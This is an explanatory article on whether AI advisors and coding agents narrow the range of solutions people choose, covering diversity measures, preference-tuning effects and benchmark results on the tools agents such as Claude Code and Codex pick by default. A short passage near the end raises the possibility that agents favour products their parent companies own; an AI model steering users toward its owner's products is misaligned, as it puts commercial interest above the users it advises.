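# Does AI Advice Steer Many Users Toward the Same Conventional Solutions?

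## What the question is and how variety is measured

An AI advisor is an AI system that suggests an approach to a user or, like a coding agent, chooses one and carries it out. (A coding agent reads a software project, writes and edits its files, runs tests and installs the software it needs.) Millions of people now ask a few such systems practical questions, such as how to build a piece of software, how to bring a product to market or which method suits a study. Many of the answers are reasonable. The open question is whether people collectively try a narrower range of approaches when so many of them take advice from so few systems.

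*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) approximated a situation in which many small teams ask a coding agent which database to use for a new web application. Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, a firm that also sells benchmarks to software vendors. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests like "i need a database, what should i use" in three small starter projects. They used five wordings and three models, and repeated each combination three times. Of the 135 answers, 125 had a clear main choice. PostgreSQL, a free and long-established database system, was chosen in 73 of them. Supabase, a hosted service built on PostgreSQL, was chosen in 30, and SQLite, which keeps everything in one file, in 20. In the project most like a startup's subscription product, PostgreSQL's share ranged from 79% to 100% depending on the model, according to a breakdown by Amplifying.

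So each team would get a sensible answer, and most teams with that kind of project would get the same one. PostgreSQL is a conventional solution here, meaning the one most often used before for this kind of problem, whether or not it is the best. Teams that ask how to organize a product launch could also get the same answer, but it would be a plan with a dozen steps, which is much harder to compare than the name of a database.

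### Repetition, convergence and harm

Worry about cases like this usually bundles three claims together, and people often quote evidence for one as if it settled the others.

One claim is that the models give the same answer again and again. A repeated-prompt test can establish this without human participants. The researcher asks one or more models the same open question many times and counts the different answers, roughly as Ong and Vikati did.

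Another claim is that people who use the models end up with more similar solutions. Testing this claim of convergence requires evidence about people, because they can ignore the advice, edit it or ask for alternatives. They also bring different problems. Ong and Vikati found that rewording a request changed Claude Code's picks much less than changing the project did. For hosting, it picked Vercel for Next.js web applications and mostly picked Railway for a Python project. A very repetitive advisor can therefore still give varied advice if its users' projects differ in ways that affect its answers.

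The claim about harm, that convergence leaves people worse off as a group, is the hardest to show. If PostgreSQL is the best choice for nearly all of those teams, their agreement just means that nearly all of them chose well. Ong and Vikati say they cannot tell whether a tool is favored because it is good or because it appears often in the training data.

### One person's range and the group's range

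Collective diversity is how much different people's solutions to the same task differ. It can fall even as each person's range grows. Say ten programmers each use three libraries (packages of reusable code), with no overlap, so the group uses thirty. If an assistant then gets all ten to switch to the same six, each programmer's range doubles, but the group's drops from thirty to six. Programmers who use AI do try more libraries than before, but the group's range could still have grown or shrunk.

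Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, measured the same effect with Google, before it added AI answers to its results. They gave 244 undergraduates three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, and let about half of them use Google. For umbrellas, a search turned up ready-made lists, and students with Google named 9.72 uses on average, against 7.76 for students without it. They then pooled the lists of randomly chosen students, drawing 10,000 pools at every size from one to twenty, and counted the distinct uses in each. Pools of up to eight students contained more distinct uses with Google, but larger pools contained more without it. Part of the reason is that 13 of the 68 students who searched for umbrella uses gave the same first three, in the same order.

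For the shield, a search offered only two suggestions, and Google made no significant difference to the individual student. Yet pools of students without Google still produced more distinct uses at every pool size. This difference is hard to explain by students copying the same list, because the search gave them so few suggestions to copy.

Related evidence comes from chess, where the AI involved is not a language model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes work by Riedl and Bogert on 52,000 players who used AI analysis tools. It reports that the feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar opening moves.

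Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) point out in *One Tool, One Taste?* that a population can contain one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates. One user's very original result is therefore poor evidence about variety among users.

### How researchers put a number on variety

The simplest measure is a table showing the share of users, projects or papers for each tool or topic. It omits very little, but two long tables are hard to compare, so researchers often reduce the shares to an effective number of approaches, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

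Suppose four approaches have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The squares of the shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the effective number of approaches is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. If the shares change to 80, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the squares add up to 0.655 and the effective number falls to about 1.5. Four approaches are still in use, but the population is more concentrated than one split evenly between two approaches. The sum of squares is also the chance that two users picked at random (allowing the same user twice) have the same approach, which rises from 30% to about 66% in this example.

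The effective number barely reflects rare approaches, because squaring makes small shares tiny. If fifty different approaches at 0.1 percent each replaced one of the 5 percent approaches, the number of approaches in use would jump from 4 to 53, but the effective number would stay at 1.5. This is a problem for anyone interested in rare experiments that might later become important. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use a related measure called Hill-Shannon diversity, which gives rare items more weight. Its formula is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of each item.

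| Shares of users | Approaches in use | Effective number | Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10% | 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 80, 10, 5, 5% | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 80, 10, 5%, and fifty at 0.1% | 53 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

All of these figures depend on what counts as the same approach. The database picks above come to 2.4 effective approaches if PostgreSQL and Supabase are counted as separate choices. But Supabase runs on PostgreSQL, and in one sample answer that Amplifying published, Claude Code recommends PostgreSQL and then sets it up through Supabase. If the two are counted as one choice, the same 125 answers come to 1.4. Both counts are valid, since a company that sells database hosting would want to count the two separately, while someone worried about a flaw in PostgreSQL itself would want to count them together.

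When people produce lists or plans, researchers count distinct ideas instead. A person or a program groups the ideas that mean the same thing and counts the groups. In the umbrella experiment, one research assistant had full discretion over the grouping and sorted the umbrella ideas into 92 categories. A plain count gives an idea that one person had the same weight as an idea that everyone had. The count also grows as more answers are collected, and it keeps growing for longer when the source is varied, so comparing equal numbers of answers from a varied source and a repetitive one can understate the gap between them. Wright and colleagues address this by estimating how much of each source's full range of ideas a sample has captured, then trimming the samples to equal coverage.

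Long texts and designs rarely fall into neat categories, so researchers usually measure their similarity directly. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The researcher then averages the distance over all pairs. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) defines collective diversity as the average of 1 − k over pairs of solutions, where k is a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical ones. If k can only be 1 (same approach) or 0 (different approach), this average becomes one minus the sum of squared shares. The vector method is therefore closely related to the effective number, and the main difference is that vectors allow for degrees of similarity.

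Distances between vectors can misrepresent how much recommendations vary. Two answers can recommend PostgreSQL in very different prose, and two nearly identical paragraphs can differ only in the database they recommend. The choice of formula also matters. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 vector-based measures on datasets that varied one property at a time, either the number of groups, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the groups were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on each of the three tests.

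The Vendi Score is a hybrid that computes an effective number from pairwise similarities and needs no categories. A score of m means that a sample is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items (*The Vendi Score*, 2022). Boussioux and colleagues applied several measures to 73 websites that students had built with AI tools. The effective number of designs was 6 with squared shares, 8 with the Shannon version and 12 with a Vendi Score, so any single figure depends heavily on the measure used.

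### Compared with what?

Homogenization is a fall in collective diversity compared with what the same people would have produced otherwise. The comparison matters because every source of advice would fail if measured against perfect variety, and nobody should expect a few hundred teams to choose a few hundred different databases. Before AI advisors, these teams would have searched the web, opened a textbook, hired a consultant or read Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of those also steers many people toward the same few answers, as the umbrella experiment found with Google.

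A study of web design could easily mistake an older trend for an effect of AI. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research by Goree and others, who found that websites grew more alike after 2007, partly because designers shared libraries and frameworks and had to fit their pages to phones. Similar-looking sites from an AI tool may just continue that trend. Boussioux and colleagues accept this, and say they still need to measure agency-designed and template-built sites in the same way before they can attribute the similarity to AI.

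Wright and colleagues criticize earlier work on language models for having no baseline, and they supply one. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, split the texts into individual factual claims, and compared the variety of those claims with that of the top 40 Google results. Every model's claims were less varied than the search results. But variety rose substantially over three years of model releases, so a finding from 2023 may not hold for newer models. The comparison has limits for questions about advice, because it covers facts about topics, while advice concerns what to do. Hardly anyone reads 40 search results, either, and a person who stops at the first two may see less variety than the baseline suggests.

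Experiments usually compare AI users with people who work unaided. This isolates the effect of AI, but it will overstate how much AI changes variety in practice if the unaided people would normally have used a search engine.

Records of real behaviour have a different complication, because at any given time only some people have switched. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let a fraction x of people use the AI. Two people picked at random are both non-users with probability (1 − x)², both users with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Collective diversity is therefore

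Diversity can be measured as the average difference between the solutions of two people picked at random. If a share x of people use AI advice, the diversity of the whole population is (1 − x)² × (diversity among non-users) + x² × (diversity among users) + 2x(1 − x) × (average difference between a user and a non-user). The three weights are the probabilities of picking two non-users, two users, or one of each.

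As a made-up example, suppose two people's answers differ on average by 0.8 if neither uses AI, 0.4 if both do, and 0.9 if only one does. Diversity, the average difference across all pairs, is then 0.8 when nobody uses AI. At 20% adoption it rises slightly, to 0.82, because the AI's answers differ from those people already gave. It falls to 0.75 at 50% adoption and 0.4 at full adoption. Data from the early years of a technology could therefore show variety holding steady or even growing before it falls sharply.

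### The main positions

The best-known warning comes from Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in a cognitive science journal. They argue that language models learn from text that over-represents some groups and ways of thinking, and that training favours frequent patterns over rare ones. Preference tuning, which adjusts a model toward answers that human raters prefer, narrows the output further. People then absorb the models' phrasing, framing and reasoning, and what those people write becomes training data for the next models. Sourati and colleagues think this puts at risk the mix of perspectives that groups need to solve problems.

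Sourati and colleagues also argue that language models differ from earlier sources of convergence such as schools, books and search engines. People have to absorb and apply the knowledge or ways of reasoning they get from those sources, and they adapt them along the way. A language model can do the reasoning and the wording for the user, which removes the step at which people used to diverge. This argument seems to fit a coding agent that installs a database on its own much better than it fits a manager who reads a suggested launch plan and still has to make it work with a particular staff and budget. The article's evidence also leans toward writing style, opinions and creative tasks. Sourati and colleagues note that the field lacks studies that follow reasoning and ideation over years, so their claim about lasting change in how people think is still a forecast.

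Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that some standardization helps. Teams that use the same database can share documentation and hire from the same pool of people. According to a university news article by Bittel, *Study Reveals That Internet Searches Can Hinder Creativity*, Oppenheimer and Patterson say of their own results that convergence matters little for everyday tasks but more for large social problems where groups need many different strategies.

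Another view emphasizes how many options each person learns about. Someone who would have known one way to do a job now hears about several, and may not care what a thousand strangers heard. This can be the right view for a small team working on its own. In the umbrella task, for example, groups of eight or fewer came up with more uses when they had Google.

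## Why many users get the same answer

A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, where common approaches appear far more often than rare ones. A model trained this way predicts the most likely next word, and "by definition, that's average," said Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*.

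The training text can explain why one answer is the most common, but not why the others would nearly disappear. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose half of the relevant text recommends option A for some problem, 30% recommends B and 20% recommends C. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would still recommend C to about one in five users, so its advice would be as varied as the text.

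### How preference tuning sharpens the odds

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the sharpening to the people who rate answers for preference tuning. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters who see two equally good answers should tend to prefer the more typical one. Zhang and colleagues write the score for answer y to question x as

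r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability that the model gave this answer before tuning, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how much raters like typical text for its own sake.

Tuning looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty (with weight β) for moving away from the original model. Mathematicians already know the best solution to this kind of problem. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. The typicality term becomes an extra power of the original probability, because exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref to the power α/β. The noise depends only on the question, so it cancels in the rescaling. That leaves

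π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels too. The tuned model then raises the original probabilities to the power γ, which is above one whenever raters prefer typical text at all. If γ is three, the shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives 78, 17 and 5 percent.

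| Exponent γ | Option A | Option B | Option C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.2 |

A rare answer can still win if it is good enough, but the bias means it has to be better than it otherwise would. At an exponent of three, C needs three times the advantage in usefulness to match A that it would need if raters had no bias. Narrowing can also be harmless, because if A really is the best option, tuning will favor it even when α is zero.

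To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model they used to measure typicality.

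These values show the direction of the bias, but not the exponent for any real product. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and each developer chooses its own β. Correctness is also only part of usefulness, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clearer writing.

For advice, a bigger gap is that the HelpSteer test measures how typical the wording is. A very unusual plan for launching a product can be written in ordinary sentences, and it isn't obvious that raters would mark it down. Zhang and colleagues give one example that tests the choice itself. When they asked models to name a US state, the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked for several answers with probabilities (the "verbalized sampling" of the title), the probabilities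 came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. The alternatives were apparently still in the model, but the ordinary way of asking rarely produced them.

Other researchers point to preference tuning, although it is probably not the only cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's comparison of training stages, in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. After preference tuning, 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all meant the same thing. But TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, and a model should always give the same answer to many of them. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on examples can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

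In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues attribute similar answers to the hidden template that marks which parts of a chat come from the user and which from the assistant. They found that these markers narrow the range of answers to open-ended requests, even when the model picks words more randomly than usual.

Replacing human raters with models may not help much. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that grade text favored text they could easily predict, no matter who wrote it. At first, the models had seemed to favor their own writing.

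The random draw can narrow the range of answers further. A common setting called top-p makes the software consider only the most likely next words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. If the possible next words were A, B and C, with probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%, this setting would remove C and raise A to 82%.

### What happens when researchers ask again and again

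Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known repeated-prompt test of open-ended questions in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 15% of which asked for ideas or brainstorming. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported results for 25 models in detail. For each model and request, they used an embedding model to measure the average similarity between pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request, where 1 means identical.

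Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising." Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so even if they have no idea in common, their similarity will be well above the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using Jiang and colleagues' own data, they examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs scored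 above 0.8. Among all same-request pairs, Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8 with a setting meant to increase variety. So the answers do converge, but a good deal less than the raw scores suggest.

Counting ideas shows the similarity more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Some answers offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that settled on one, the river's share was 85%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify, still a large share for a task with no right answer.

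The metaphor test has no human comparison group. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might do so nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tasks to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork, to write a chain of up to 20 words in which each word suggests the next, and to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. Individually, the models were about as original as the people. The table gives the average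 distance between the answers of two different models or two different people, where 0 means identical.

| Task | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The second row tests whether the models just format their answers alike. Limiting the comparison to one-word answers halves the gap between models and people, from 0.28 to 0.14, so format may account for a good part of it. The remaining gap is still large by the usual statistical standards. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the top score, only raised their distance on the first task from 0.459 to 0.576. Drawing words more randomly also made the answers more varied, but Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity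 of AI models* that the models soon produced gibberish.

Tasks like thinking of uses for a fork have no best answer, so agreement on them can't reflect a shared judgment about quality. This makes them a clean test of repetition but a poor guide to questions like which database to choose, where models may agree because one option is better.

Both of these studies used the same wording with every model, whereas real users phrase things differently. Wright and colleagues, who found all 27 of their models less varied than Google's results, used 200 phrasings for each topic. The gap was modest for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Its claims had an average Hill-Shannon diversity of 2,621, against 3,110 for the search results, so the search results were 18.7% more varied. (The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly calls GPT-5 18.7%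 less varied, when these figures make it about 16% less varied.) Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum, because their sample captured less of the full range of search results than of the models' claims.

Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues think this may be because larger models memorize more. Letting a model consult web pages before answering made its answers considerably more varied. Newer releases also gave more varied answers in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 was released in 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so the current gap could be smaller.

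### Why models from different companies agree

If each company's model had its own favorite answer, people using different models would still get fairly varied answers. Preference tuning alone doesn't explain why the favorites coincide, because sharpening models' existing leanings makes them agree more only if they already lean the same way. Suppose two models both give answers A, B and C with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and tuning cubes those shares and rescales them to total 100 percent. The chance that the models give the same answer rises from 38% to 64%. If the second model starts with the shares of A and B swapped, the chance falls from 34% to 27%.

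The most obvious reason language models lean toward the same answers is that they learn from similar text. Wenger told Dolan that most of them train on massive collections of scraped internet data, so they have all seen roughly the same thing. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that the models have similar designs, all learn by predicting the next word, and are tuned in overlapping ways. If people generally prefer typical text, as Zhang and colleagues think, raters at different companies will also push models in the same direction without coordinating.

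Models may also give similar answers because they are trained on each other's output. Text written by one company's model can end up on the web or in a training set that another company uses. Jiang and colleagues list this and shared data sources as possible explanations, but they say the causes remain unclear because companies don't publish the details of their training.

One result from Wenger and Kenett is consistent with an industry-wide cause. They tested five of Meta's Llama models on an extended version of the object task. The average distance between these models was 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies, a difference well within what chance could produce. Coming from the same company seems to have added very little similarity beyond what all the models already had.

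The agreement extends to ideas for products and services. In *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of how well prompts can push models away from obvious ideas, models from several providers kept proposing digital and technological solutions. More specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, but the models' proposals still resembled each other. A team that asks a second company's model for a fresh perspective may therefore get ideas more similar to the first model's than it expects.

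### What users add, reject and accept

Repeated-prompt tests end when the model answers, but users may give more context and may not accept the first reply. Jiang and colleagues kept only requests of 15 to 200 characters and looked at a single reply to each. A user might paste a budget, describe an unusual customer or show the model a half-finished project. Any of these could change the answer, as the type of project did in Ong and Vikati's test.

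Users can also reject or edit the AI's answer. Suppose half of the users in the earlier example accept an answer drawn from the sharpened odds of 78, 17 and 5 percent, while the others decide for themselves and split 50, 30 and 20. The overall shares are then 64, 23 and 12.5 percent, and the effective number of approaches is 2.1, about halfway between the 2.6 without AI and the 1.6 if everyone accepts. A test that records only the AI's answers can't show how many users accept them.

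Many users will probably accept the AI's answer even when it isn't quite what they wanted. Explaining exactly what they want takes time, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes the model as guessing whatever they leave out. A sensible user stops explaining when more detail is no longer worth the effort, and can still be better off using the AI despite the imperfect result. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) cites research suggesting that polished answers are also harder to reject.

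*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models this effect across a population. In its basic model, each user's preference is a point on a line, the preferences follow a bell curve, and the AI receives a noisy signal of what the user wants. The AI's best guess lies between that signal and the average preference. If the noise has as much variance as the preferences, the best guess is exactly halfway, and the outputs have half the variance of the preferences. This happens even though the AI makes the best possible guess for each person and has no bias toward typical text. People with unusual preferences limit the effect if they make the effort to explain what they want or work without the AI. However, the model applies to matters of taste, where the user already knows how to do the task and the output works, while users who ask for technical advice often don't know what to ask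 for.

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), the study Matz discussed with CBS News, examines what happens when AI makes the final choice. It first used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each person, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the person already followed. Compared with random choice, it favored pages with more followers. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for one personalized with a profile of the user. But the personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more (0.31 against 0.21). According to CBS News, Matz describes this as AI playing it safe within a user's preferences.

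In a second experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents based on the newer GPT-5-mini then chose from the same lists. The generic agent had no information about the participants, so it had no basis for giving different people different lists. Its picks were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than the participants' own. The personalized agent chose less popular items than the participants had. Its selections covered as many categories as theirs, but the items were somewhat more alike in content. Personalization may therefore keep users different from one another while making each user's choices more predictable.

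In these comparisons the agents made the choices, although CBS News describes the AI as nudging people toward more conventional ones. Matz and colleagues also tested something closer to a nudge. Before the agents made any choices, some participants saw the films, books and podcasts in an order set by ChatGPT, while others saw them in random order. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied the participants' choices were. But they could all browse the full 150 items, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a film usually sees only a handful.

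## What coding assistants choose when the user does not say

Repeated choices are easy to study in software because the code shows which libraries a program uses. People who ask an AI for a program often don't say which libraries they want, so the AI's defaults end up in the software.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these defaults in eight models from six companies, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. The first test used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the library used in the reference solution. Each model solved every task three times, with an instruction to use some external library. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, heavily. In up to 45% of the tasks where they imported it, the reference solution didn't use it.

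Some of that 45% may not have been needless, because a reference solution is only one way to do a task. The instruction to use a library could also have inflated the figure, although Twist and colleagues saw similar preferences when they loosened the instruction. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, so by this count the models were about as varied as the reference solutions to the same tasks, which used 34. Twist and colleagues take the models' count as a sign of low diversity because they compare it with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that have over 100,000 downloads.

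The models' choices varied much less when they were asked to start whole projects. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five kinds of project. For a database project, all eight models used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of their answers. For a web server, 88% of all answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative whose following on the code-sharing site GitHub was growing faster. For deep learning, GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch and Mistral 7B always used Keras. A team could therefore get a different deep learning library by switching models, but rarely by asking the same model again.

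The models also strongly favored Python, using it for 90 to 97% of their solutions to ordinary programming tasks, depending on the model. Twist and colleagues then described five projects for which they consider Python a poor choice because it runs slowly and handles parallel work badly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

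The 58% is a share of combinations, not of programs, and results varied widely between projects. Python was the top choice of seven of the eight models for a trading platform that has to react very quickly, but of only two for a web server that handles many requests at once. The prompts asked for "initial code", and a programmer might reasonably sketch even a fast system in Python before writing the real one.

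### What the models recommend and what they write

The models' advice makes the sketching explanation less convincing. Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank the best languages for the same five projects. The top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models generally didn't rank Python highly, and sometimes left it off the list, but still wrote the code in it. So someone who asks which language to use, and follows the answer, will often end up with a program in a different language from someone who only asks for the code.

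For libraries, Twist and colleagues compared the full order of the recommendations with the order of actual use, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. They found statistically significant agreement in only 9 of 40 combinations, with values from 0.41 to 0.73. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the result for languages, because a model that uses SQLAlchemy every time gives almost no ranking to compare, even if SQLAlchemy is also its top recommendation.

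It isn't clear why the models' advice doesn't match their code. Twist and colleagues suggest that no single judgment about which technology suits a project guides both. Another possibility is that a question about languages resembles articles that weigh several options, while a request for code resembles the code files in the training data. The models used Python more than its share of public code would suggest, so Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favor Python when they assemble the training data or later tune the models.

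Either way, the models can name alternatives that they rarely use by default. Repeatedly prompting them only for advice could therefore produce much more variety than the software they write contains.

### What Claude Code installs

Coding agents look at the project before they choose, which could make their defaults more varied. Ong and Vikati's test of Claude Code covered 20 categories of tool, including databases. They collected 2,430 responses in February 2026, and 2,073 had a clear main choice. Claude Code chose GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and publishes code, in 152 of the 162 picks in its category (94%). It never picked the competitors GitLab CI, CircleCI or Jenkins, although it sometimes listed them as alternatives. For payments, it chose Stripe in 64 of 70 picks (91%).

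Claude Code's choices varied much more in other categories. For background jobs, tasks a program runs outside the user's view, the most common tool got 14 of 55 picks. In 12% of all picks, Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of choosing an existing product.

The results for single categories are less solid than the total of 2,430 responses suggests. The 90 payment responses, for example, came from five wordings of the question in two JavaScript web applications, repeated with the same or another model. The 91% therefore measures how reliably Claude Code picks Stripe for those two projects. Across all categories, 136 responses ended with a clarifying question instead of a choice, such as how many jobs the user expected to run. Real users would answer, and their answers might lead to different tools.

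In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the questions with Claude Fable 5, a newer model. Fable 5 chose custom code in 163 of 761 picks (21%), compared with 11 to 14% for the three models in the February test. Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends at the same time as Fable 5's, chose it in 20.5%. The most common choice also changed in six categories. The table shows four of them and three where it stayed the same.

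| Category | February 2026, three models | July 2026, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 152 of 162 | GitHub Actions, 55 of 55 |
| Payments | Stripe, 64 of 70 | Stripe, 21 of 21 |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 73 of 125 | PostgreSQL, 24 of 45 |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 32 of 77 | Custom code, 16 of 28 |
| Tracking data within a web page | Zustand, 57 of 88 | TanStack Query, 16 of 30 |
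| Background jobs | BullMQ, 14 of 55 | ARQ, 5 of 17 |
| Libraries for database access | SQLModel, 29 of 83 | Drizzle, 13 of 29 |

Some of these changes are less meaningful than they seem. SQLModel works with Python and Drizzle with JavaScript, so they aren't alternatives for the same project. SQLModel led by only two picks in February, and Drizzle was already the favorite in the Next.js project. ARQ's lead is based on five answers. The change in caching is more convincing, because custom code's share rose steadily across five models, from none of Sonnet 4.5's picks to 57% of Fable 5's.

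Custom code also makes it harder to say what counts as the same approach. Fable 5's 16 caches are separate pieces of code, so a flaw in one published library wouldn't affect them all, though they could still share a mistake that the model tends to make. But their designs are nearly interchangeable. They store results in the program's own memory, and all 16 came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement.

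An agent's defaults can also depend on what it can finish alone. In one web application, Fable 5 wrote its own login system and explained that Supabase would require an account and keys "only you can create." Many users could get the same homemade login because the agent can't sign up for a service on their behalf, a reason that has little to do with how good Supabase is or how often it appears in training data.

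Amplifying sells benchmarks, so it has a commercial reason to present the agent's defaults as important. But not all of its figures suggest uniform advice. In 13 of the 20 categories, Fable 5's most common choice depended on the project. For testing, Fable 5 always chose pytest in the Python project and usually chose Vitest in the JavaScript ones.

### How much a second company's agent adds

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, across twelve categories and five projects, including two written in Go and Ruby. The agents' most common choice was the same in seven categories. In six of those it was custom code, and the only product they agreed on was Grafana, for collecting logs.

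The two agents differed most on software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and related tools. Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of its answers and Codex in 13%, while Codex picked Node.js in half. From Amplifying's shares, the effective number of approaches is 2.3 for Claude Code and 3.2 for Codex. If users were split evenly between the two agents, it would be 3.7. So the second company adds more variety here than one might expect from the creativity tests, in which models from different companies were almost as alike as models from the same one. But each agent gave only 30 answers in this category, and the gap was smaller in the other eleven categories.

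Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. OpenAI bought Statsig, a service for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). Codex picked Statsig in 27% of its answers about feature flags, while Claude Code never picked it. These gaps could mean that the agents favor their owners' products, but Amplifying cautions that differences in documentation or training data could produce the same pattern. If companies did steer users this way, they would create a few large groups of similar software, one for each AI company.

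### Web pages that look alike

Some of these choices are visible on the finished website. In February, Claude Code picked shadcn/ui, a collection of ready-made buttons, menus and other interface parts, in 64 of 71 answers about such parts. It picked Tailwind CSS, a styling system, in 52 of 76 answers about styling. Teams can customize both, but those that keep the default settings will have very similar buttons and spacing.

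By July, shadcn/ui's share had fallen to 11 of 21 picks, all in the Next.js project. All 10 picks in the other project went to a rival collection called Mantine. The effective number of component collections rose from about 1.2 to 2.0, but two teams with the same kind of project would still get the same components every time.

The similarity that Boussioux and colleagues measured among student websites could come from ready-made components and also from the layout, colors and wording that the AI picks when the user doesn't.

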